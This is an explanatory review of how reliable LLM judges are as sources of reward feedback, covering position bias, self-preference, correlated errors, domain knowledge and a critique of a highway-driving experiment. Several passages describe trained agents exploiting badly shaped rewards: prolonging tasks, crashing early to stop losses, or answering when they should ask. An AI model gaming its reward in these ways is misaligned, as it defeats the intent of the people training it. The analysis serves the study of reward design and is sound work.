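A judge with a position bias favours an answer because of its place in the comparison. People do this too. Wu describes a classic experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost, though none of them mentioned position as a reason.

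Norman and colleagues gave LLM judges pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot conversations, and showed each pair in both orders. A judge with no position bias would choose each position 50% of the time.

| Judge | Share of choices for the favoured position |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 69.2% |

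Newer judges were not always better, and two models from the same company could differ greatly. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning to make the comparison fair, so the results might change with reasoning on.

Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias, yet when it judged the same pair again in the same order, its agreement with itself was 0.992 out of 1. A team that tested only this consistency would rate the judge very highly.

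A judge's position bias also depends on the task. When the order of the answers was swapped, the median judge changed its verdict on about 9% of pairs in MT-Bench and about 17% in JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured one position only 54% of the time on MT-Bench. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a dataset of text summaries, its verdict was unstable under reordering in 908 cases. It chose the summary shown second both times in 794 of these, and the summary shown first both times in only one. A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, says that position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality.

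The order of the answers can also distort measurements of how well an LLM agrees with people. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), agreement rose from 63.0% to 69.3% when the researchers moved the human-preferred answer from first to second place, even though the judge was no better at recognising what people like.

The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge every pair in both orders and average the results. Suppose answer A is better by 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale, so that an unbiased judge would choose it 62% of the time, and suppose the judge adds 1.0 to whichever answer comes second. A then wins 38% of the time when it comes first and 82% when it comes second. The average is 60%, close to the unbiased 62%. If the bonus for second place were 3.0, A would win 8% and 97% of the time, and the average would be only 52%. Averaging would still favour the better answer, but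 most of the information would be lost.

Showing each pair once, in random order, requires half as many judgments as showing it in both orders. It turns position bias into noise, because each answer is equally likely to be in the favoured position. Engineers can do the same for human raters. Asking in both orders works better for LLMs than for people, since a person would probably recognise the pair and repeat their first verdict.

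### Self-preference

Human raters rarely judge their own writing, but in RLAIF the same LLM may write the answers and judge them. If it favours its own answers, training will reinforce whatever it already does.

Measuring how much an LLM judge favors its own answers is difficult because those answers may actually be better. Researchers therefore compare the judge's verdicts with more reliable ones, as in *Beyond the Surface* (2025), or use only questions with known answers. Even then, a judge that can't solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer simply because it repeats the same mistake. It might be just as likely to choose a wrong answer from another model of similar ability.

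*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) used models of similar ability as a control. On a set of maths problems, Llama 3.2 3B's measured preference for its own answers fell from 30.6% to −5.1%, and Qwen2.5 72B's from 54.1% to 20.0%. The average across 11 models fell almost to zero. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, seven of the 11 models still had a statistically significant self-preference. Self-preference therefore seems real, but earlier measurements probably exaggerated it.

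These models date from 2024, and the evidence on whether larger models are less biased is mixed. *Beyond the Surface* found that larger models had less self-preference, but in the maths test above, Qwen2.5 72B had the most self-preference left after the correction. Neither result is a good guide to how biased the best judges of 2026 are.

LLM judges may favour their own answers because they prefer predictable text. An LLM assigns a probability to every word it reads, and its own answers get high probabilities. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites research in which judges favoured more predictable text, which suggests that their preference for their own answers may be part of a general preference for familiar text. If so, using a judge from another company helps only if different text is predictable to that judge. The same text may be predictable to both models if one learned from the other's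 output, which is how preference leakage arises.

### The wording of the prompt

An engineer can change an LLM judge's scores by changing a sentence in its instructions. Xu and colleagues had judges score the same answers under two prompts. The average score was about 8.5 out of 10 when the prompt asked judges to be fair, and about 5.5 when it told them that only truly exceptional answers deserve 7 or more.

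Human raters also follow instructions, and earlier results showed that their verdicts depend on the format of the question. But an LLM judge usually uses the same prompt for every verdict, so one badly chosen sentence affects all of them in the same way, whereas a large group of human raters will interpret that sentence in different ways.

A three-point drop is harmless if the engineer only compares scores, because the differences stay the same. It can matter when an agent adds up rewards over time. Suppose the engineer subtracts 7 from every score so that mediocre behaviour earns about zero. Under the lenient prompt, an ordinary step earns 1.5, so the agent gains by prolonging the task. Under the strict prompt, the same step earns −1.5, so the agent gains by finishing early, even by crashing.

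Smaller changes, such as a single word in the question, can affect the ranking too. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes an experiment with maths problems in which words such as "more" or "less" in the question made LLMs more likely to give answers containing the same word. An engineer could check a judge for this bias by asking which of two cars drove more safely and then which drove less safely. If the judge names the same car both times, the wording has biased its answer.

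### When several judges make the same mistake

The standard way to handle unreliable judges is to combine several verdicts. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. If one LLM is also right 70% of the time but makes the same mistakes each time it is asked, the majority of five of its verdicts is still right only 70% of the time.

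Using five different judges usually gives something in between. Suppose all five share a bias that makes them wrong on the same 20% of questions. On the rest, each is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others, so each is still right 70% of the time overall. The majority is then right about 79% of the time. Adding more judges can raise this toward 80% but no higher, because every judge is wrong on the shared 20%.

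Researchers summarise this with a formula from survey statistics:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine independent judges if their errors are uncorrelated, and as one if the correlation is 1.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine LLMs from seven model families on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had given. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge, at 71.8%. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been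 right about 94% of the time.

Agreement between the judges was weak evidence that their answer was right. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly helped. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Even accurate LLM judges can make many of the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test of how well judges recognise the better answer. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The models come from three different companies, which suggests that combining judges from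 several companies protects against shared errors less than one might hope.

Adding weaker judges with different faults had mixed results:

| Judges | Effective number | Majority right on RewardBench | Majority right on a safety dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 on both | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| These three, three Gemini models and five small open models | 3.8 and 3.1 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

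On RewardBench, the small models were much less accurate and made the majority vote less accurate. On the safety dataset, the best judges had little advantage, so a wider range of judges helped. An engineer can't tell in advance whether a wider range will help or hurt, so Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the panel on a small set of examples with trusted labels.

Human raters share errors too. Kohli estimated that ten human labels on the same sentences were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine LLMs. This suggests that people's mistakes are more varied, but the comparison favours people. The most common human label was treated as the correct answer, so a mistake that most people make would have counted as correct and an LLM that avoided it as wrong. The estimate also used pooled labels without tracking who gave them, so it could not detect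 a rater who made the same kind of mistake throughout.

The formula applies to people as well as LLMs. If the average correlation between raters' errors is 0.2, ten raters are worth about 3.6 independent ones, and adding more raters can never raise that number above 5. Most of the people who trained the cake-baking robot gave more praise than punishment from the start, so hiring more trainers like them wouldn't have made the average reward less positive.

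## When does an LLM know too little about the domain to judge?

An LLM judge may lack relevant facts, such as which foods interfere with a drug. It may lack knowledge of how a physical or simulated system behaves, such as how far a car slides when it brakes on ice. Or it may lack information about what the people concerned want, such as whether a particular passenger would rather arrive early or avoid feeling sick. An engineer can write missing facts into the prompt, but she usually needs data from the system to describe how it behaves, and only those people can tell her what they want.

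### How close LLM judges come to specialists

Specialists disagree with each other, so researchers usually treat agreement between specialists as the upper limit for an LLM's agreement with them. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, compared three LLM judges with physicians on five tasks, using the same published rubrics. They counted two scores as agreeing if the scores differed by at most 1 point on a 0–5 scale or, on other scales, by at most 10% of the full range.

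| What the judges scored | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses of published hospital cases | 74% | 83% | 87% | 92% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, on a 19-point rubric | 28% | 68% | 30% | 67% |
| Decisions on managing a patient | 84% | 80% | 71% | 95% |
| Consultation notes | 82% | 78% | 75% | 77% |
| Diagnoses of emergency patients | 91% | 86% | 87% | 88% |

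On three of the five tasks, at least one judge matched the physicians, but no single judge matched them on more than two. An engineer who picks a judge without testing it on her own task may therefore get much worse performance than the best results suggest.

Some of the very low agreement figures may reflect strictness more than ignorance. On the 19-point rubric, GPT-5 gave an average score of 59% of the maximum, while the physicians gave 74%. A judge that scored every answer exactly 15 percentage points too low would rank all the answers correctly but never count as agreeing with the physicians. But no judge was consistently strict. Claude was the harshest of the three judges on the published cases and the most lenient on the emergency patients, so one correction for all tasks wouldn't work.

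LLMs sometimes agree with specialists better than other specialists do. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of LLMs came closer to the main expert panel's scores than a second human panel did. *LEXam* (2025) reports a similar result for 50 answers to law exam questions, which compared each of three legal experts with the average of the other two. The combined score of several LLMs was closer to that average than the single expert's score was on 34 to 37 of the answers, depending on the expert. Part of this advantage is statistical, because combining several judges' scores smooths out their individual quirks, and the single expert's score was not combined with any others.

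The newest models seem to have closed more of the gap. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), two people compared pairs of answers to 120 queries and chose the same answer on 110 of them, or about 92%. Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with them 90% of the time and GPT-6 Sol about 79%. The LLM judges preferred one of the two systems on 65% to 72% of the queries, and the two people preferred it on 67% and 68%, so the LLM judges' errors look more like noise than bias. However, the two people were quality-assurance specialists at a data company, so the result is weak evidence about agreement with doctors.

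The figures were much lower two years earlier. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists choose between pairs of chatbot answers in their own fields. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, while the specialists agreed with each other 75% and 72% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%, so GPT-4 closed about half the gap between chance and the specialists' agreement with each other. Claude Opus 5.5 closed nearly all of the equivalent gap on the health check-up answers, though the tasks and the evaluators were different.

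Some of GPT-4's mistakes were systematic. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave the user a probable diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked problems of this kind. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, whereas the specialists worried about overwhelming a patient. A judge that knows too little to assess an answer's substance may rely on a visible feature instead, such as the amount of detail, which biases its judgments.

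### When high agreement is misleading

Two judges who call almost everything harmful will agree most of the time even if neither reads the text. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If an LLM and an expert each call 90% of a counsellor's replies harmful, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them by chance alone. If they actually agree on 88%, κ is 0.06 / 0.18, or about 0.33. Similarly, the LLM judge in *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of safety in mental health conversations, agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of 100 dialogues, but κ was only 0.33 to 0.39.

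A judge's measured agreement with experts also depends on the reference used. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. Unreliable expert scores can also severely limit the agreement a judge can reach. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of simulated Japanese counselling, the reliability of a single expert's score was at most 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so matching one expert would prove little. The comments are more informative than the scores, because the experts complained of shallow emotional reflection while the LLMs often rewarded a respectful tone and a coherent structure.

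LLM judges are often too lenient. In *Mind Companion* (2026), an LLM judge gave GPT-5.2's therapeutic responses an average of 6.65, while mental health professionals gave them 5.30. The judge still ranked GPT-5.2 and the human therapists in the same order as the professionals did, so its leniency would matter little in a comparison.

Leniency is more harmful when it applies to one type of answer. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested how AI models respond when a medical question leaves out something important. All four LLM judges accepted more of the 50 answers than the stricter of two clinicians did, and the extra acceptances were concentrated in cases where the information didn't settle the clinical question. An agent trained on such verdicts could earn reward for answering when it should have asked for more information, and adding a fifth judge with the same leniency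 wouldn't fix this.

### Missing facts or a missing standard?

Buckley and colleagues also tried to improve a judge by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B, an open model, on physicians' scores for between 2 and 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose from 82% to 92% on the published hospital cases. On the 19-point rubric, training on 93 scored answers about two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%. Putting five scored examples in the prompt instead had mixed results, and on consultation notes it lowered agreement from 76% to 67%.

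The model probably learned how these physicians apply their rubric, since it can't learn much medicine from ninety-three answers about two patients. This suggests that much of the original gap came from different standards rather than missing medical knowledge. Buckley and colleagues warn that the repaired judge also inherits its panel's preferences and biases, just as a reward model inherits those of its raters.

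A detailed rubric can supply facts that an LLM judge lacks. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), the small model GPT-5.4-mini agreed with trained annotators on 95% of 3,864 rubric items. Each item covers one narrow point, so the rubric's writer has already done much of the expert's work.

An LLM can judge poorly even when it is given the right answer. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o marked AI-written answers to a Polish legal exam using the criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave higher marks than the examining committee and missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee had found. An LLM can also miss a difference between answers that is obvious to specialists. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025), lawyers clearly preferred one chatbot's answers to another's,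 while an LLM judge found no meaningful difference. Training an agent on that judge's scores would not teach it to write the kind of answers the lawyers preferred.

Sometimes specialists have no agreed standard. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three Thai bar examiners and 26 LLMs mark the same 15 essays using the same official regulation and model answers. Everyone broadly agreed on ten essays. The other five answered a question about whether a company is bound by its director's acts. Some candidates reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the decisive section of the law, which protects people who deal with the company in good faith. The regulation has no rule for that omission. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

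On these disputed answers, 22 of the 26 LLMs scored in or near the majority's range, and none consistently scored in the third examiner's range. The third examiner may have been right, since a lawyer who omits the decisive section could lose the case. An engineer who chooses the LLM that agrees best with the panel's average will choose one that shares the majority's view. High agreement among several LLMs will then hide the disagreement among qualified people.

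### What these particular users want

A judge may know the field but not the user's situation. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), three PhD students in health informatics and an LLM judge scored chatbots' replies to health misinformation. The students agreed least, both with each other and with the LLM, on how well a reply fitted the individual user's situation. This is probably because the students and the LLM all had to guess the user's needs from the text they saw.

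Telling the LLM to act as an expert doesn't fill this gap. When Szymanski and colleagues asked which answer was better tailored to the client, GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 56% of the time, and 44% when told to act as a dietitian. There were few questions, so the drop may be chance, but there was no sign of improvement. To tailor advice, a dietitian would normally ask what the client eats and can afford. An engineer can similarly collect users' preferences and put them in the judge's prompt.

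### Lay raters lack domain knowledge too

Most people who supply feedback for RLHF aren't specialists either. Szymanski and colleagues repeated their experiment with lay users, who agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time, more often than the dietitians or psychologists did. They suggest that LLMs learn lay preferences because lay people supply most of the training feedback. If so, replacing crowd workers with an LLM would change little on these questions, and dietitians would object to the verdicts of both.

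LLM judges can now recognise some things that lay raters miss. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply three times to each of about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice: once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The friend replies more often endorsed the user's view of what had happened and who was to blame, while the therapist replies more often suggested another way of seeing it.

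Lay raters found the different versions about equally helpful. A majority of them noticed that a reply endorsed the user's view in only 60% of the cases where two clinically trained annotators both found that it did. Two LLM judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, agreed substantially with the trained annotators. The researchers designed the judges' nine-part rubric with a clinical psychologist, so some of the expertise came from her field and not from the LLMs. Still, training an agent on the lay ratings would have done little to stop it from telling angry people that they were right.

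In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers rated 900 AI responses for how well they supported people's control over their own decisions. OpenAI's o3 agreed more closely with the workers' average than individual workers did with the average of the others (0.58 against 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). When the researchers reviewed cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, they tended to side with o3 and suspected that the workers knew too little or had hurried. The researchers had designed the test themselves, so their opinion isn't independent evidence.

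The objection that LLMs lack domain knowledge is therefore a good argument for keeping specialists, but a much weaker one for keeping crowd workers.

### Judging progress in a simulated world

Control tasks show whether an LLM understands how actions change a situation. *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used tasks in which an agent moves around a grid towards a goal. In the harder versions, one or two locked doors block the way, and the agent has to fetch the right key first. The researchers described two consecutive states in words and asked an LLM whether the move from one to the other was good. They could work out the right answer, so they measured how often each LLM ranked the states correctly in 1,000 pairs.

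| Judge | No locked doors | One locked door | Two locked doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 69% | 54% | 58% |
| Mixtral | 76% | 65% | 60% |
| Llama-3 70B | 93% | 89% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 98% | 99% |

With one locked door, Llama-3 8B did barely better than chance, while GPT-4 was almost perfect. A better model was enough to remove nearly all the errors on simple tasks like these.

To make the weaker models usable too, the researchers first fitted a score for each state to the LLM's rankings, using the Bradley-Terry formula. This alone removed some errors, because the fitted score combines evidence from many pairs. With one locked door, accuracy rose from 89% to 97% for Llama-3 70B. For Llama-3 8B it rose only from 54% to 55%, since there was little correct information to combine.

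Engineers often use such a score directly as the reward. Lin and colleagues reward the change in it:

reward = score of the new state − score of the previous state

This resembles the potential-based shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell. An agent that steps forward and then back earns nothing overall, because the second reward cancels the first. The researchers use this method mainly for cases where the LLM is unsure. If the LLM gives inconsistent answers when asked about the same pair several times, the two states end up with almost the same score. The agent then gets almost no reward for the move, which is better than a misleading one.

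### Why the remedy doesn't remove bias

The size of the reward follows from the formula. Suppose a share c of the LLM's replies rank the new state higher. The best-fitting scores are those for which the Bradley-Terry probability equals c, so

reward = ln(c / (1 − c))

| Share of replies that rank the new state higher | Reward for the move |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | −2.20 |

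Lin and colleagues prove only the 50% case, but the other cases follow from the same loss function if the model can fit each pair exactly. At 90%, the reward is ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2.

This method reduces the effect of noise, but it gives the full reward for a consistent mistake because the calculation doesn't depend on whether the replies are correct. Suppose the key is on the left and the locked door is on the right, and an LLM that ignores the lock prefers a step to the right 90% of the time. The agent earns 2.2 points for moving away from the key, the same as a good judge with the same consistency would give it for moving towards the key. The agent will go to the locked door and stay there.

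The researchers' most impressive test used only random errors, which they added to correct rankings until 60% were right. With one simulated query per pair, the agents learned almost nothing, but with ten they did nearly as well as possible. Repeated queries wouldn't help an LLM that got the same 40% of pairs wrong every time.

Real LLMs make both kinds of error. When the researchers asked Mixtral about each pair five times, agents learned faster than with a single query, so some of its errors must have been inconsistent. They had chosen Mixtral because it was the most inconsistent of the four LLMs, so the others might benefit less.

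In one experiment, LLMs judged a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, which should move forward without falling. The prompt asked them to compare the robot's speed in two consecutive states. According to the researchers, Mixtral and Llama-3 8B consistently encouraged it to go faster and faster instead of simply moving forward. With these two judges, using the score directly as the reward worked better than rewarding the change in score. The researchers suspect that the weaker models couldn't handle the prompt, but the prompt also left out the requirement not to fall.

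### Unfamiliar environments

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, tested LLMs on web tasks, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and a simulated robot arm. To see whether an LLM understood how these environments behave, they showed it a situation and an action and asked it to choose between the real next observation and a random one. They also asked it to work out which action had led from one observation to the next. It did relatively poorly on both tests.

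Even so, reward models fitted to LLMs' comparisons were useful in all four environments, while the performance of reward code written by LLMs depended heavily on the information each environment provided. An LLM was much less successful when it chose the agent's actions itself, except on the web tasks. An LLM seems to need less knowledge to recognise progress than to make it.

The judge also needs to see enough of the agent's history. In NetHack, the researchers wanted feedback that would encourage exploration, so they showed the LLM sequences of observations instead of single ones. The agent did badly when the reward model could see only the current observation. This makes sense because a single observation of a room doesn't show whether the agent has already been there.

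The clearest failure was on a robot arm task called "sweep-into". The judge was PaliGemma, a model that takes in both images and text, and agents trained on its feedback succeeded only 15% of the time. PaliGemma also did poorly at predicting captions for images from the task. Fine-tuning it on about 100 image captions written by GPT-4o was enough for agents to do much better, and its scores on most general tests fell only slightly. When the researchers instead trained PaliGemma to control the arm directly, it improved at the task but lost most of its general knowledge.

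The researchers present fine-tuning as a remedy for environments with unfamiliar dynamics, or rules for how actions change the situation. But captions describe what is in a picture, not what will happen if the arm moves. PaliGemma probably learned to recognise the object and its position, which is enough to judge whether the object has moved closer to its target. To decide whether a car is following too closely, a judge must also predict what will happen if the car in front brakes.

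## Does the highway-driving experiment show that LLM feedback is less biased?

The experiment does not show this, mainly because no people took part. Its "human feedback" came from tables of rules, some of which Nazir and Banerjee wrote to be bad. They argue that off-the-shelf LLMs avoid the biases that reward models inherit from human raters. The results also depend on the version of the experiment, because the September 2025 revision used different biased rules from the March 2025 original.

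### How the experiment worked

The agent drove a simulated car in highway-env, on a four-lane road with 50 other vehicles. Each drive lasted 40 steps of one second, or until the car crashed. Nazir and Banerjee recorded drives by an existing policy, added feedback to the simulator's reward at each step, and trained a new policy on the result. They compared four sources of feedback:

- a table of rules, standing in for a person, that scored each step directly
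- a reward model fitted to the table's scores, a method they took from *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (2023)
- an LLM that scored each step
- an LLM that checked the table's scores and replaced any that it considered biased

The LLM was a version of Mistral with about 7 billion parameters, used without further training. Its prompt listed the car's state, action and lane, the next state, the simulator's reward and whether the car had crashed. The LLM had to judge whether the action was effective (+2), ineffective (−2) or neither (0), and whether the simulator's reward was appropriate (+1) or not (−1). Elsewhere in the paper these values are ±0.5 and ±0.2, and it is unclear which values the agents received.

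The rules covered lane changes, collision avoidance and speed. These are some of the scores in the revised version:

| Situation | Ideal rules | Aggressive rules | Reckless rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lane changes | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Two or three lane changes | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Possible collision within two seconds, car brakes | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Possible collision within two seconds, car accelerates | 0 | +2 | +1 |
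| Safe path ahead | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Low speed in dense traffic | +2 | −2 | −2 |

### The results in both versions

The main measure was the simulator's own reward, added up over a drive and averaged across drives.

| Feedback | March 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal rules, used directly | 28.472 | 28.472 |
| Ideal rules, through a reward model | 28.472 | 27.608 |
| LLM | 28.472 | 28.472 |
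| LLM checking biased rules | 28.472 | 28.472 |
| Aggressive rules, used directly | 9.006 | 5.863 |
| Aggressive rules, through a reward model | 24.269 | 29.431 |
| "Conservative" rules, used directly | 7.039 | not tested |
| "Conservative" rules, through a reward model | 24.269 | not tested |
| Reckless rules, used directly | not tested | 1.840 |
| Reckless rules, through a reward model | not tested | 25.448 |

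The revised abstract says that biased human feedback reduced the average reward by nearly 94%, which refers to the fall from 28.472 to 1.840 under the reckless rules. In the first version, the largest fall was 75%, to 7.039. The 94% figure comes from a new set of rules and is no stronger evidence about people than the 75% figure.

Nazir and Banerjee also tested two harder scenarios. In one, the car starts in a right-hand lane full of vehicles travelling at 15 to 20 metres per second, with faster traffic beside it. In the other, a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second blocks the middle lane. In both versions of the paper, the LLM and the ideal rules scored the same, 14.174 in the first scenario and 13.299 in the second. Biased rules used directly scored between 3.596 and 7.187 in the paper's first version, and between 4.332 and 6.812 in the revision.

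The revision adds Reacher, a task in which a two-jointed robot arm has to touch a target. Rewards are negative, so scores closer to zero are better. The LLM scored −11.637, the ideal rules −38.210, the aggressive rules −80.336 and the reckless rules −30.009. This is the only task where the LLM beat rules that were meant to be unbiased. But the reckless rules beat them too, which suggests that the "ideal" rules were poor. Readers can't check this, because Nazir and Banerjee describe the Reacher rules only as conceptually similar to the driving ones. They also list the reckless result as a 21% fall in performance, but it is a 21% improvement on the ideal rules.

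### What a score of 28.472 means

Identical scores to three decimal places suggest that something other than the quality of the feedback was limiting the agents. The highest possible score was not the limit. The Farama Foundation's code for the simulator adds up the bonuses and penalties at each step and rescales the sum to between 0 and 1:

reward = (1 + 0.4 × speed + 0.1 × lane − crash) / 1.5

Here "speed" rises from 0 at 20 metres per second to 1 at 30, "lane" rises from 0 in the left-hand lane to 1 in the right-hand lane, and "crash" is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise. A car that drives at 30 metres per second in the right-hand lane throughout earns 40.

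A car driving at 20 earns no speed bonus. If it stays in its lane, and that lane is on average two-thirds of the way to the right, it earns 1.067 / 1.5 = 0.711 per step, or 28.44 over 40 steps, which is almost exactly what the best agents earned.

The same calculation works for the harder scenarios, where the average drives lasted 20.2 and 19.6 steps. Suppose the car stays in its lane at a speed of 20 until it crashes. In the right-hand lane, a 20.2-step drive has 19.2 ordinary steps at 0.733 and one crash step at 0.067, which add up to 14.15.

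| Scenario | Car that holds its lane at 20 m/s | Reported for the LLM and the ideal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Standard highway | 28.44, without crashing | 28.472 |
| Congested right-hand lane | 14.15, crashing every time | 14.174 |
| Slow vehicle in the middle lane | 13.27, crashing every time | 13.299 |

Every reported score is about 0.03 higher than the calculated one, probably because the car starts at a speed of 25 and takes a moment to slow down. Nazir and Banerjee don't describe how the agents drove, so this is an inference, but all three scores are very unlikely to match this closely by chance.

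The agents had apparently learned to slow down and stay in lane, which was enough to avoid a crash on the standard highway. But a car that stays in lane at 20 m/s behind a vehicle doing 15 m/s gets 5 metres closer every second and eventually hits it. In the harder scenarios, LLM feedback seems to have matched the ideal rules because cars trained with either one always crashed, yet Nazir and Banerjee present these scenarios as evidence that LLM feedback is robust.

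The agents may not have needed any feedback to learn this habit. An ordinary step on the road earns at least 0.67 from the simulator, so the simulator's reward already favors staying on the road as long as possible. The experiment has no control group trained on that reward alone, so we can't tell whether the LLM's scores helped, did nothing or did some harm that this test was too easy to reveal. Training was also short, at 10,000 steps in the revised version, which is only 250 full-length drives.

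### Why the biased rules did so much damage

The biases that Nazir and Banerjee tested were too large to support their conclusion that "even minor biases" in human feedback can seriously harm an agent. The aggressive table reverses the sign of nine of the 18 scores in the ideal table. The first version's "conservative" profile was misleadingly named because it rewarded lane changes and accelerating towards a possible collision. Agents trained on it lasted 8.2 steps on average, compared with 10.2 for agents trained on the aggressive rules.

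The rules also outweighed the simulator's reward. Suppose a car keeps its lane at low speed in dense traffic, with a safe path ahead. The ideal rules give it 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 points for the step, while the aggressive and reckless rules both give it −6. The simulator adds at most 1, so under those two sets of rules the agent loses at least 5 points for every second of careful driving and can stop the losses by crashing. The simulator's designers forbade negative rewards to avoid this incentive. The agent could also earn points by weaving through traffic at speed, but it would first have to learn to do that without crashing, and the average drive under the reckless rules lasted three seconds.

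The LLM's feedback may have been capable of much less harm. If its scores were ±0.5 and ±0.2, the lowest total it could give a step was −0.7, which roughly cancels the simulator's reward of 0.67 or more. Even an LLM that gave every step the lowest score would then have given the agent almost no reason to crash. If the scores were ±2 and ±1, the lowest total was −3, and an LLM that gave it to every step could also have taught the agent to crash. A fair comparison would use scores of the same size for both sources.

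Changing how the scores enter the reward can also limit the damage. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), an LLM proposes a series of subgoals, and the agent's extra reward comes from potential-based shaping. With this shaping, biased scores could still have slowed learning, but they could not have made an early crash the best policy. Nazir and Banerjee added their scores directly to the reward, which doesn't give this protection.

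### What the LLM was told

The LLM's prompt included the simulator's reward and whether the car had crashed. The reward was also the measure of success, so the LLM could do reasonably well by repeating information from its prompt. Someone watching the car would see a crash but not the reward. A rater judging driving has to recognise danger before the crash, and this experiment barely tested whether the LLM could do that.

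The one reply that Nazir and Banerjee print for this method is not encouraging. The car had crashed, and the LLM called its action ineffective. It also wrote that no action was specified, although the prompt has a field for the action, and then claimed that the agent had done nothing to avoid the collision. It objected that the reward of 0.075 was positive despite the crash, but rewards in this simulator are never negative, and 0.075 is very low compared with the usual 0.67 or more. One sentence in the prompt explaining the reward scale would have filled this gap in the LLM's domain knowledge.

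### The reward model softened the bias

Nazir and Banerjee's results count against their warning that reward models may amplify bias. In the first version, agents trained directly on biased rules scored 9.006 and 7.039, while agents trained through a reward model scored 24.269 with either set of rules. In the revision, the reward model raised the score from 1.840 to 25.448 for the reckless rules and from 5.863 to 29.431 for the aggressive ones. The last score is higher than that of any unbiased method, including the LLM. They acknowledge that the reward model acted as a buffer, but they don't revise their argument.

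Averaging across raters can't explain this, because each reward model learned from a single table. The reason may be that the reward model scored only the car's current state, while the rules also scored lane changes and acceleration. A reward model has difficulty learning to reward lane changes if they aren't in its input. If this is the reason, the bias shrank because the model failed to learn much of the feedback, and it would fail to learn useful feedback too. Oddly, two different sets of biased rules led to exactly the same score in the first version, perhaps because the reward model had learned so little from either that the agents behaved alike.

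The experiment therefore can't support the claim that engineers should avoid reward models, although none of this shows that reward models generally reduce bias. Nazir and Banerjee also never fitted a reward model to the LLM's scores, so they can't separate the effect of replacing the rater from the effect of removing the reward model.

### Did the LLM correct the biased scores?

In the fourth method, the LLM received the rules' score for each step and replaced any score it judged biased. In the paper's example, the car crashed on a step that the rules had scored 4.0. The LLM changed the score to −1.5, which is clearly an improvement.

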